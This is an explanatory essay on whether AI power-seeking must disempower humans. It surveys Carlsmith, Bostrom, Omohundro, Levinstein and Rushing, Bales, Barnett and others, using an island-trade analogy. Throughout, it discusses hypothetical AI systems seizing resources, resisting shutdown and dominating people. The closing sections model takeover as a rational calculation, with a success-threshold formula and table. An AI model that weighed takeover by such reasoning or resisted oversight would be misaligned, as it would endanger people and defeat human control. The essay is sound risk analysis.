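# Whether AI acquisition of power must come at the expense of human power

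## The question and its terms

Many researchers and philosophers fear that advanced artificial intelligence could bring about a global catastrophe. One of their main arguments is that an AI system with almost any goal would do better at it with more money, computing capacity and influence. Capable systems will therefore tend to seek these forms of power, and people may end up with little say over their own future. Critics accept much of this argument but question whether an AI system's gain in power must be anybody else's loss.

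Suppose an AI system runs a firm without human managers on an island that depends on trade. In one case, the firm invents cheaper medicines, sells them to willing buyers and earns a fortune. In another, it gains control of the island's only port, so it can decide which merchants may ship and at what fee, and can deter the parliament from passing laws it opposes. Most people would say that either firm had gained power. Only the firm with the port has clearly taken power from others, because the merchants and the parliament can no longer do things they could do before. But a firm that earned a large enough fortune could buy the port, and much of the dispute is about when that would happen.

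### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the argument for catastrophe in six steps, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070, on this argument:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outdo the best people at tasks which bring power (research, engineering, strategy, persuasion), that make plans in pursuit of objectives, and that understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans.
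2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways turn out to be much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways. Carlsmith's rough marker is more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. This scales up until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
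6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave each step a rough personal probability and arrived at about 5 percent for the whole chain. In May 2022 he raised the figure to more than 10 percent.

The systems in steps 3 to 5 are misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from what people want of them. A misaligned system need not seek power. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends current to town A but none to town B. That may do serious harm, but the harm stays within what the system already controls. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted the engineers who came to disconnect it.

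Carlsmith uses the word "power" in several ways in his argument. In a footnote he defines it as, roughly, the type of thing that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment. Both of the island's firms have plenty of power in this sense. Step 5 is about the power that people lose. Step 4 falls between these two uses, and Carlsmith words it in two ways. In his abstract the systems seek power over humans, while in the full statement they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, and he doesn't say over whom.

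This is not a fallacy as it stands, because a fortune made by selling medicine would not meet the marker in step 4, and step 5 has its own probability. But Carlsmith's basic reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that power is useful "almost by definition", and only the broad kind of power is useful by definition. His list of what power-seeking might look like ranges from getting access to money and making backup copies to weakening human institutions and overpowering people outright. The argument needs a further reason to expect the last items on that list as well as the first.

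### Power to and power over

Two terms distinguish the senses of power. *Power to* is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes it wants. *Power over* is an agent's ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do, or to prevent them from doing what they otherwise would. The medicine firm has gained a great deal of *power to*. The port firm has *power over* the merchants, which also gives it a lot of *power to*.

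People don't value "power to" and "power over" equally. Carlsmith remarks that for most people it makes little sense to devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, yet most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) give a similar example: the overwhelming majority would take an easy 10 million dollars, but many would actively avoid becoming president of the United States. Money is mostly "power to", while the presidency brings a large amount of "power over" and would only get in the way of someone who wanted to play professional baseball.

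Levinstein and Rushing find three meanings of "power" in arguments about AI. The first is control over resources that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions, such as a president or the head of a large company has. The second, which they call goal-robust power, is being well placed to reach one's own goal whatever happens. If the bus to the airport breaks down, a traveller with money for a taxi is better placed than one without, and her money takes nothing from the other traveller. The third is used by an observer who does not know what an agent wants, and who calls it powerful if it is well placed for a wide variety of goals. They think an AI system with goals will predictably seek goal-robust power. They are much less sure that it would seek control of resources, the kind of power that threatens people, and they personally estimate a 25 percent chance that an advanced system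 would pursue power in an existentially threatening way.

### Instrumental convergence

The argument that AI systems will seek power because it is useful rests on a thesis called *instrumental convergence*. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argued that certain means make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The usual examples are staying in existence and acquiring resources.

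Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the definition combines two claims. The first is that something would help an agent achieve a goal. The second is that agents will pursue it, which is harder to establish because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad could use the money in a bank, but he would not rob it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue such means to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad hopes to collect his monthly pay, few people rob banks, and very few try to rule the world. These examples differ in how much the agent seeks and in whether anyone else has to lose by it, since an employer pays wages willingly.

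### Zero-sum in what?

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what several parties do, has terms for whether one party's gain is another's loss. A situation is *constant-sum*, or *zero-sum*, when the parties' payoffs add up to a fixed total, so that one gains only what others lose. It is *positive-sum* when all parties can gain at once. Payoffs here are utilities, numbers that represent how strongly each party prefers one outcome to another. The LessWrong essay *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* warns against mistaking them for money or property.

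An exchange can be zero-sum in money without being zero-sum in utility. When someone buys medicine for ten dollars, the money only changes hands, but both people are better pleased than before because the buyer wanted the medicine more than the money and the seller wanted the money more. Both people can gain even when they are only dividing money. Suppose two people must divide 100 dollars, and they can either toss a coin for the whole sum or take 50 each. The total is the same either way, but if both dislike risk, both prefer the even split. Two players could never share such a preference in a game that is zero-sum in utility.

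Utilities also have no common unit, so their totals can mislead. In the game of matching pennies, Alice scores 1 if two coins match and Bob scores 1 if they differ, so the total is always 1. If Alice's scores are multiplied by 100, the total is sometimes 100 and sometimes 1, yet both players should play exactly as before. Every outcome that is better for Alice is still worse for Bob. The essay calls a game "completely adversarial" if no possible outcome is better than another for everybody. A reader in the comments suggests a handier habit of saying what a thing is zero-sum *in*. Politics is zero-sum in parliamentary seats, because their number is limited, but some parliaments still govern everyone better than others do. Likewise, the island's port is zero-sum in control but may not be zero-sum in the islanders' welfare.

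Whether an interaction is positive-sum also depends on the baseline. Another commenter imagines two people who arm-wrestle for a candy bar. The match is positive-sum if neither would otherwise have had any candy, zero-sum if they would have shared the bar, and negative-sum if each would have had one. Similarly, people who trade with AI-run firms could be much better off than in a world without AI, but worse off than in a world with the same technology where people had kept the port.

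*Rivalrous* describes a good, or a power, that one party can have only to the extent that another does not. Sandwiches are rivalrous, unlike mathematical proofs. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a group of friends ordering pizza to show that power can be either. The friends all like the same toppings, and are so deferential that if any one of them proposed something else, the rest would go along. Each of them can therefore get any pizza, and nobody's power reduces anybody else's. If they instead want different toppings and will not give way, one of them can get the pizza she wants only if the others lack the power to prevent it. Tarsney concludes that power must be at least partly rivalrous in that case, but leaves open how far, and in what circumstances, an agent that seeks power must also seek to disempower others.

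Whether an AI system has reason to seek power over people depends on its surroundings as well as its goals. In *Lower stakes alignment scenario*, the AI researcher Alexander Turner imagines a universe split into two halves, with the AI system in the right half and no people there. The system might still have goals its makers dislike, but it would have no instrumental reason to seek power over them.

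### Absolute and relative human power

"People lose power" can mean two things. *Absolute human power* is what people can achieve, regardless of how much others can achieve. *Relative human power* is people's share of control over resources and decisions, compared with that of AI systems. Say the islanders begin with 100 machines, the only ones on the island. Twenty years later they have 300 and the AI-run firms have 2,700. The islanders' absolute power has risen, because they can make three times as much as before, but their relative power has fallen, because their share of the machines has dropped from 100 percent to 10. If they now closed the firms and, as a result, lost the skill to run more than 100 machines, they would regain their full share, but their output would fall by two-thirds.

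Which of these they ought to prefer depends on what they want the machines for. For growing food, 300 is better than 100. In an auction for the last building plot, or in a fight, the tenth matters. *Disempowerment* is a large loss, sudden or gradual, of people's ability to shape what happens to them. In principle, it could come about through an absolute or a relative loss of power, and Carlsmith writes at one point of people ending up disempowered "relative to the power-seeking systems we've created". He does not assume that people should always keep power. He is concerned with disempowerment by systems out of human control, so a parliament that lets an AI system draw up the port's timetable, and can take the job back, is not yet an example.

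### The two positions and the evidence

Matthew Barnett, a critic who writes on AI and economics, argues that trade, compromise and the legal system are usually more efficient ways to get resources than taking them from others. People want housing and food but mostly do not steal them, and Barnett doubts that shared values are the reason, since criminal law would be largely unnecessary if everyone had the same goals. On this view, anyone who expects power-seeking to turn harmful when AI systems do it needs to explain why. A comment under Carlsmith's later post *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* makes the related point that a takeover could be easy and still irrational, if a system that cared only about paperclips worked out that it would end up with one fewer paperclip. Jason Crawford, in an essay for The Roots of Progress, also argues against too much concern about power-seeking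 AI. Thorstad makes the narrower claim that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish the strong version that the catastrophe argument needs.

The best-known defenders of instrumental convergence are Stephen Omohundro, who wrote on the subject in 2008, and Bostrom. As Tarsney points out, power has little explicit role in either's early paper; later writers grouped survival, resources and self-improvement under that name. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, summarize the case. An agent with more resources, knowledge and lasting influence is usually better placed to get what it wants, and if AI systems seek these on a large scale, they may come into conflict with people. They might disempower people to prevent interference, or seize resources that people rely on. Defenders add that matter and energy are finite and that many decisions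 can go only one way. The argument is strongest for a system with an *unbounded goal*, one that more resources always serve better. Even so, one of Bales and colleagues' own examples is a system that wants to prove theorems and trades for help, using money to hire research assistants. Defenders have to explain when trade would stop being the better choice.

Several kinds of evidence bear on this question, and each has different limits. Conceptual analysis can show where an argument confuses "power to" with "power over", but it cannot predict what any real system will do. Arguments about which means suit which goals are more relevant to behaviour, though they depend on guesses about the goals. Formal models prove results only for the agents and environments they assume; their best-known measure is Turner's POWER, the average value an agent can attain over many possible goals. Economists can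 work out when an agent gains more by taking than by trading, given the losses from a fight and the odds of winning it, and can study who would outbid whom for land and energy. Physical accounting can estimate the upper limit on matter and energy, but not when it would be reached. Institutional analysis identifies decisions, such as who runs the port, that people and AI systems cannot each make in their own way. Experiments record how artificial agents behaved in small environments built for them. Observation of AI in use today covers real systems, most of them still under human ownership and supervision. The historical evidence includes trading companies that came to govern whole territories, but these were run by people rather than AI systems.

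## Conceptual analysis of power to act and power over people

If power over people is one kind of power to act, then an AI system that wants more power to act has at least some reason to want power over people. If the two are different things, we need a separate explanation of why the system would want both. Political theorists argued about whether the two differ long before anyone raised the question about AI, and many started from the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition of power.

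### Dahl's measure

In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They all do so, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A police officer who makes traffic turn left at a junction where most of it goes straight on does have power over the drivers. Dahl measures this power by comparing two probabilities:

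power of A over B = (chance that B does something if A acts) − (chance that B does it if A does not act)

In Dahl's example, one of his students, Jones, has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance stays at 1 percent, so asking politely gives Dahl no power over Jones. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 percent, and Dahl's power is 0.98, the difference between the two probabilities. This figure applies only to that threat and to Jones's holiday reading.

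Nothing in Dahl's definition requires B to lose, as *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* (Read, 2012) points out. Jones may well be better off for having read the book. The definition became zero-sum only when researchers applied it. They had to know what B would otherwise have done, and they assumed that B would have followed his own preferences or interests, so they looked for cases in which B acted against those preferences or interests. Open contests were the easiest to observe, so research on power came to focus largely on winners and losers.

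Dahl also doubted that anyone could add up different people's power. He could get each of ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from staying too long. Dahl thought any answer about who had more power would be arbitrary, because the cases differ in what people do, how many do it and how much the probability of their doing it changes. Without a common unit, nobody can show that one party's gain in power over people equals another's loss.

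Dahl had only people and their organizations in mind, but the subtraction works equally well if A is an AI system. It does not depend on what A intends, so a system could have power over people without trying to get it.

### Can the total grow?

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that a small group at the top of American business, the military and the federal government made the decisions that mattered most. Mills defined the powerful as those who could get their way even if others resisted. The sociologist Talcott Parsons objected that this definition made power a fixed quantity, which some people hold only because others go without. In *Parsons's Critique of the Power Elite Thesis*, Scott (2017) treats this objection as the foundation of Parsons's own theory of power.

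In 1963, Parsons proposed instead that power can grow the way money grows in a banking system. If an islander deposits 100 dollars and the bank lends 90 of them to a builder, the islander can still spend 100 dollars and the builder can now spend 90, so between them they have 190. This works as long as depositors trust the bank and do not all withdraw their money at once. *The Concept of Influence* argues that influence can expand in the same way, and that power is not zero-sum either. Influence rests on solidarity, much as a currency might rest on gold, because people are readiest to believe someone who is "one of us". Members of a voluntary association can lend it their names and reputations, which help it persuade people who don't know the details of its case. Similarly, a parliament that people trust can commit an island to a twenty-year harbour plan that the island's few police officers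 could never enforce.

Anthony Giddens, another sociologist, objected in *`Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968) that Parsons's treatment was at least as partisan as the view it was meant to replace, and that Parsons set aside most of the disputed points as unimportant. The bank's lending may increase what the islanders can spend altogether, but the bank still decides who gets a loan, and it could refuse a builder who had criticized it. Parsons's argument shows that total power can grow, but some people could still gain a great deal of power over others as it does.

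Michael Mann's *The Sources of Social Power* (1986) covers both kinds of power, calling the power of some people over others *distributive power* and what people can do by cooperating *collective power*. Who Rules America's *Studying Power* classifies Dahl's definition as distributive. The two kinds often grow together. A hundred islanders can dig a canal that none of them could dig alone, but they will probably need a foreman, who can then tell the other ninety-nine where to dig. If an AI system is the best foreman available, people may gain collective power by working under it while losing distributive power to it.

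People outside the group can lose too. In Read's account of Machiavelli, the Senate and the people of Rome could both gain power, but only by conquering others together. An alliance between AI systems and some people could likewise be positive-sum for its members but disastrous for everyone else.

Some theorists still hold that power is inherently zero-sum. Read cites Robert Gilpin, a scholar of international relations, who accepts that two states can both grow richer but holds that one state's gain in power must be another's loss, because power is always relative. This is true of *relative human power*, since shares always add up to 100 percent, but it does not follow for *absolute human power*. Read finds Parsons's theory "insightful but flawed", but he also thinks the zero-sum view cannot explain relations that mix conflict with cooperation, such as competition between parties that accept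 the rules of a democracy.

### One concept or two?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) explains that some theorists, including Amy Allen and Steven Lukes, treat "power over" as a special case of "power to". They define power as a capacity, and power over people as the capacity to impose one's will on them. Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think "power to" and "power over" are fundamentally different concepts, and that combining them in one account is a mistake.

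Pamela Pansardi argues in *Power to and power over* (2012) that "power to" is also about social relations, so the two terms describe two aspects of a single concept, social power. An islander's power to export grain, for instance, depends on sailors who will carry it and officials who will let it through. Peter Morriss, in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, accepts that people depend on one another but considers this a fact about the world that doesn't change the concept of power as an ability. *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) judges their exchange inconclusive and proposes a position in between.

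The argument about AI does not depend on settling this dispute. If Pansardi is right, a fortune gives its owner power only because other people will sell things for money, but people who sell willingly need not lose any power. If Pitkin is right that the concepts are distinct, control of the island's port is still very useful. The special-case view, on which power over people is one kind of power to act, fits both facts most simply. Anyone who can make others act can bring about more outcomes, but so can someone who learns to fish on an uninhabited island, with nobody to command. An AI system that seeks power to act therefore has a reason to seek power over people, but only as one means among many, and it may be one that takes a lot of resources.

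### The pun on power

Levinstein and Rushing apply a similar distinction to AI. One premise in their short version of the case for catastrophe is that capable AI systems will be under natural pressure to pursue power at people's expense. They discuss this premise under the heading "A Pun on Power" because the sense of "power" that makes power-seeking likely differs from the sense that makes it dangerous.

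The dangerous kind of power is *resource control power*, the control over people and resources that a president has. It includes the ability to withhold things that are valuable to humanity. Controlling all the iron on Earth would count, but controlling one of Jupiter's moons would not matter to humanity's fate in the same way, however useful the moon might be for some goal. If an AI system had enough resource control power, people would continue to exist only as long as it allowed them to.

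The likely kind of power is *goal robust power*, which means being well placed to achieve one's own goal whatever happens. Near the end of a game of chess, a player can often work out the exact moves that lead to checkmate. In the opening she cannot see that far ahead, so she tries to control the centre of the board, which will help her almost whatever her opponent does. What gives an agent goal robust power depends on its goal and its other abilities. Money is of little use to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and a car is much more useful to someone who can drive.

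*Goal agnostic power* is power as judged by an observer who has to guess at the agent's goals. By this standard the presidency is only somewhat powerful, because it helps with some goals, such as changing national carbon emissions, and hinders others, such as avoiding the press. People who do not know an AI system's goals have to rely on such guesses to predict its behaviour, although the system itself has no reason to care about them. They can be fairly confident that it would try to survive, at least until it had achieved what it wanted, and less confident that it would want to get rich.

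Levinstein and Rushing expect AI systems with goals to seek goal-robust power because this is part of planning well. An agent with a distant goal cannot foresee everything that might go wrong, so it does better if it prepares for many possibilities. There are exceptions, such as gambling on a fragile plan with a small chance of extreme success, but one would not normally expect them of a capable planner.

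It is much harder to predict that the agent will also want control of resources. Someone who wants 100,000 followers on Twitter could become famous for something else, get rich and pay people to follow, write scathing posts, or take over the world and force everyone to follow. The best choice depends on the person's talents and starting position. A system that wants to calculate the digits of π might seize chip factories, but it might do better to ensure a healthy economy that keeps producing and improving chips. Levinstein and Rushing also imagine that it might seed the galaxy with hardy microorganisms that calculate π, which could survive disasters that would destroy other computers. This example is less reassuring than the healthy economy, because a system that fills the galaxy with engineered life could do people great harm without trying to control them.

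They take no position on whether AI systems would seek resource control power. A system without a body might need people to trade with, and would depend on electricity and the internet, both of which make a takeover less attractive. But a takeover could be one of its best options if it saw people as a threat to its survival, or if it needed large amounts of a raw material that people also need. It might also kill people as a side effect, as people often kill animals when they develop land.

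Goal robust power can come at someone's expense, as in the chess example, where a player who takes control of the centre leaves her opponent with less of it. She is guarding against another player, whereas the traveller with money for a taxi is guarding only against a broken-down bus. An AI system's position is closer to the chess player's if people are among the most likely obstacles to its plans, because preparing for surprises then includes preparing for what people might do.

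Levinstein and Rushing's 25 percent estimate of dangerous power-seeking is not comparable with Carlsmith's 5 percent, which covers all six of his steps. The 25 percent estimate assumes that an advanced AI system exists, and it covers only whether the system would seek power dangerously, not whether it would succeed.

### Which losses count as disempowerment?

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, mostly assumes that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and asks what people would then lose. A simple argument is that power has a "dual nature", meaning that whenever one party gains it, another is disempowered. If so, people will probably lose power if AI systems gain it. Bales replies that this argument uses "power" in two senses. AI systems would seek "power to" act, because it helps with many goals, but only "power over" people has a dual nature. One party can gain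 "power to" without disempowering another. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer may earn a fortune, and the patients can also do more than before.

The definitions therefore allow AI systems and people to gain power at the same time. Estimating how often this would happen, however, would require knowing how AI systems actually gained their power and what they did with it.

Bales distinguishes three losses that people might suffer:

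- *Domination* means being under someone's illegitimate power. A basketball coach has power over the players but does not dominate them if they consent and the coach uses it for their good.
- *Incapacitation* means losing the ability to build a good life, for instance because one can no longer get food and shelter or form friendships.
- *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

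People could suffer one of these losses without the others. AI systems that bought up all the farmland could incapacitate people without giving anyone an order. If AI systems instead left people most of the Earth's resources but took over the rest of the Milky Way, people could live well but would have no say in most of what civilization did. Bales counts this as disenfranchisement but concedes that some would not call it disempowerment.

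It is hard to say whether an AI system that pays people wages dominates them. If it pays them to do work they would not otherwise do, it has power over them by Dahl's definition. If power is legitimate only when its holder uses it in order to benefit the other person, a system that cares nothing for people dominates its employees however well it pays. The system may not dominate them if power is legitimate whenever the other person does benefit. Bales prefers the stricter test, and would weigh the harm of domination against the benefits. But many human employers also dominate their staff by that test, so we can't conclude from domination alone that something catastrophic has happened.

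Bales argues that an AI system might want power over people in order to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Both reasons apply only while the system is strong enough to control people but still has something to gain or fear from them. Bales calls this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and thinks AI systems might never enter it, or might pass through it and then leave people alone. But a system that wants land or energy could take what people need even if they were neither useful nor a threat to it.

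Bales thinks the most radical losses require systems with goals that are vast in scale and reach far into the future. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also writes about the dangers of AI, expect such systems. Bales agrees that if their assumptions hold, the case for expecting human disempowerment is relatively strong, but he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

### Dependence that grows out of trade

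A series of voluntary exchanges that benefit both sides can still leave one side with power over the other. Suppose the island's AI-run medicine firm sells a heart drug at half the usual price. Patients switch to it, and ten years later the last rival closes its factory. The firm then threatens to stop deliveries if parliament passes a new tax on its profits. If the threat makes parliament 80 percent likely to drop the tax, up from 20 percent, the firm has a power of 0.6 over parliament in this matter by Dahl's measure. It also has resource control power, which includes the ability to withhold a resource, even though every patient bought the drug willingly.

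The firm's sales alone did not give it this power, since the islanders could have ignored its threat if it had three rivals. Each purchase was good for the patient who made it, but together the purchases closed the other factories, which harmed everyone who might later need another supplier. The firm's power now depends on how quickly the islanders could replace it. If they could reopen a factory within a month, they would only have to pay the old price again. If nobody remembers how to make the drug, they have lost an option they had before the firm arrived.

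The firm might also never make such a threat. Bales discusses the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that being able to control someone is enough to dominate them. Bales thinks it fairly clear that very capable AI systems would dominate people in this sense if they ran crucial parts of the economy and the military, and so concentrates on whether they would actually use their power.

A creditor's power differs from a monopolist's because the borrower agrees to it in advance. Suppose an AI-run bank lends the island money for a new breakwater, on condition that the bank may run the port if the island misses its payments. The islanders can now build something they could not before, and the bank's hold on them ends when they repay. If the terms make repayment unlikely, that hold could last for generations. Bales mentions critics who see such power in China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme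 of investment in foreign infrastructure, and in the Bretton Woods institutions, which include the International Monetary Fund.

But debt can also give the borrower power. If the bank has lent most of its money to the island, a default would ruin the bank, so the islanders can demand easier terms. By Dahl's measure, the bank's power over the island and the island's power over the bank have both risen, so even power over others need not be constant-sum. The islanders should worry most when the bank could survive a default much more easily than they could survive losing the port.

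It can be hard to tell who has power when an adviser is indispensable. Dahl imagines a company whose top officials immediately carry out every policy the president announces, and asks who runs it. It then emerges that the head of sales had first proposed each policy to the president. Similarly, the island's prime minister might have an AI adviser whose advice has been excellent for years. If she has always followed it and achieves more of what she wants than she ever did alone, her "power to" has certainly grown.

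How much power the adviser has over her depends on what she would do if it gave her bad advice. It has little power to turn her against her own aims if she would notice and refuse, but a great deal if she would sign anything, even if it has never used that power to her disadvantage. Her decisions so far would look the same in both cases, because she has signed everything.

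## Arguments about which kind of power most goals recommend

An AI system that wants more resources can earn them or take them. The first writers on instrumental convergence wrote more about why it would want them than about how it would choose between the two. Their critics have focused on that choice.

### The original case

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In one of his examples, a computer whose only goal is to play chess well would still try to improve its software, protect itself and acquire resources, because each would help it play better.

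In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro lists "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder" as ways a system might try to get what others own. He also expects systems to look for resources in space and to get more out of what they already have, through means such as solar and fusion energy, which need not take anything from anyone else. Nothing in the chess computer's goal counts against either theft or trade, so the goal alone does not tell us which it would pick. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's argument, separates the claim that AI systems could have these drives, which Omohundro supports strongly, from the claim that they very likely would.

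Bostrom's 2012 paper explains more fully why an AI system might never have enough resources. People want more than they need partly for comfort and partly for status, friends and influence. Bostrom argues that a system without social rivals would still have reason to seek more than a modest amount, because advanced technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, including spare copies of the system and defences around it. Even a system that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the system would carry on as long as it had nothing better to do.

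Much of this argument is about resources that nobody owns. Bostrom's main case is a system without serious rivals that spreads through an uninhabited universe. He accepts that extra resources may not be worth the effort for a system that has no easy way to get them, or for one that competes with others of similar power. People matter to the argument because they are possible threats and because their bodies are made of matter the system could use. Bostrom allows that someone might arrange things so that a system that wanted to calculate digits of π would do best by promoting human welfare, but he warns that it would turn on people as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying them.

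Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue more strongly in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal, such as proving a mathematical conjecture, would want to take the resources people depend on, and would see people as a threat because they would object. The second reason for conflict depends on the first, because people would have less reason to get in the machine's way if they were glad to sell it what it needed.

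### Reasons to earn rather than take

In comments under *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Barnett argues that AI systems would do better to pursue their goals through trade and law than through a violent takeover. War uses up resources, and other AI systems would join people in resisting a takeover that would hinder their own goals. The attempt could also fail, for instance if someone exposed the plot early, and the system could then lose everything. A system that wanted paperclips could instead campaign for the right to own its labour, then sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips. Barnett does not assume that AI systems would be weaker than people or share their values. He also doubts that they would unite against humanity, and thinks a future war of conquest would more likely have people and AI systems on both sides.

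Barnett adds that if powerful agents with different values always had reason to disempower one another, as the opposing argument implies, the world should have seen far more attempts at violent takeover than it has. He gives himself as an example, since he fully shares his values with almost no one, yet nobody has violently disempowered him.

This comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because no single person could beat everyone else. Carlsmith's 2021 report gives the example of Bob, a contractor who wants money for himself. His employer can safely hire him because it pays him for his work and keeps him away from the company's bank account, and because the law deters him from stealing. If Bob were much better at hacking or avoiding detection, the same precautions might fail. Barnett replies that the legal system could become more capable too, as AI systems took on roles within it.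 He compares this to a society that genetically engineered people gradually join, whose institutions learn to police cleverer behaviour as its members become cleverer. That would work only if the AI systems in the courts and the police enforced the law against other AI systems, even when they could gain by helping them.

Crawford (2023) raises an objection that doesn't depend on trade. He doubts that anyone would build a system that pursued an ordinary goal so relentlessly. In an example he takes from Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, a system wants only to keep a button pressed. For any plan with a 99.9 percent chance of success, there is another that gives 99.99 percent and uses up one more star. Crawford argues that using a star for so small a gain would be a terrible return on investment, and that people have economic reasons to build systems that understand such things. Even a paperclip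 factory would be run for profit and would avoid flooding the market. He expects AI systems to cheat and deceive sometimes, but notes that human agents who betray the people they work for mostly take bribes or overcharge, rather than try to take over the world.

One reply is that a system with modest aims might delegate its task to another that pursued it without limit, like the sorcerer's apprentice who enchanted a broom because he was too lazy to carry water. Crawford calls this speculation on top of speculation, though he recommends against giving any advanced system an unbounded goal. A system that sought power only when the return justified the investment might also still take power from other people. It would not build fortresses around a button, but it could find that buying the only port on an island was an excellent investment.

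### How bad would the goals have to be?

Thorstad's contrast between wanting wages, robbing a bank and ruling the world leads him to ask how far an AI system's goals would have to go wrong before it would disempower humanity. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. Thorstad says the misalignment would be bad enough if the system cared far too little about the harm of disempowering people, or if it cared so much about something else that the progress it could make would outweigh that harm.

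Thorstad accepts that training can produce goals nobody intended. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where there were many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is less likely to make such a crude mistake. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognize the right answer, but replies to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the chance. Crawford likewise argues that when language models tell researchers they want money or survival, this does not show that they would secretly plan to get either, because they learned from human writing.

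The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, uses decision theory to work out what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its current desires. He finds no good reason to think such an agent is more likely than not to choose to survive or to acquire resources. One reader of the draft objected that none of Gallow's models includes an action comparable to acquiring resources, so they cannot show that agents would not do it.

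An AI system that wants to leave less to chance might disempower people because it cannot be sure what they will do, or keep the peace because it cannot be sure of winning. Keeping options open is often given as a reason to seek power, but it too could be a reason for either course. Disempowering people can close off options, since a system that drove everyone off the island could never again hire the islanders or learn from them. But people who can switch the system off also limit its options. It might therefore do best to keep them alive and useful but unable to interfere, which would still disempower them.

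However, nobody will pick an AI system's desires at random. Carlsmith credits Ben Garfinkel, another writer on AI risk, with an analogy for the mistake of relying on what most possible goals would recommend. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but this is no reason to think a particular car won't work, because engineers choose the arrangement. Carlsmith thinks it is an open empirical question whether developers can choose an AI system's motives well enough.

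### Comparing takeover with the best alternative

In Carlsmith's framework, a system compares takeover with its best alternative plan. This comparison arises only if the system can make and carry out plans, and considers takeover among them. The system must also care about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be useful. For example, a takeover would not help a system that has five minutes to fetch a coffee.

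The choice then depends on five things:

- how good the best alternative is by the system's own standards;
- how much it values the world it would control if it succeeded, which Carlsmith calls its ambition;
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing, which he calls its inhibitions;
- how likely it is to succeed;
- how much it dislikes the results of failure.

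In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith applies the same framework to an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false name.

Suppose she values her present life at 60 and the life of a rich fugitive at 90, but the shame of lying and stealing would reduce that 90 to 70. If failure is worth 0 to her and she has a 50% chance of success, the theft is worth 0.5 × 70 = 35 on average, and she should stay in her job. Even without the shame, it would be worth only 45. But if she hated her job and valued her present life at 20, she should steal the money despite the shame. In that case, a pay rise could prevent the theft as effectively as a better lock.

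### The threshold

The same calculation gives the lowest chance of success at which takeover is worthwhile. Let *V* be the value of control to the AI system, *L* the value of its best lawful option, *F* the value of a failed attempt, and *p* the chance of success. Leaving scruples aside for the moment, takeover is the better choice if

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *L*

If failure is worth nothing, *F* is 0, and the condition becomes

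*p* > *L* / *V*

A system whose lawful option is worth 0.9 of full control should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. If the lawful option is worth only 0.01 of full control, any chance above 1 percent is enough.

Punishment and scruples raise these thresholds by very different amounts. In the table, full control is worth 1, so a failure worth −1 is as bad for the system as full control is good. The scruples in the last column reduce the value of a successful takeover by 0.1.

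| Value of lawful option | Failure worth 0 | Failure worth −1 | Failure worth 0, with scruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 95% | never worthwhile |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 56% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 50.5% | 1.1% |

Mild scruples are enough to stop a system that is already nearly satisfied, but they make almost no difference to one that has little to lose. The threat of a severe penalty affects the dissatisfied system much more, raising the chance of success it needs before it tries to take power from 1 percent to about 50 percent. However, people would have to be able to carry out the threat, and some systems may not care what happens to them after they fail.

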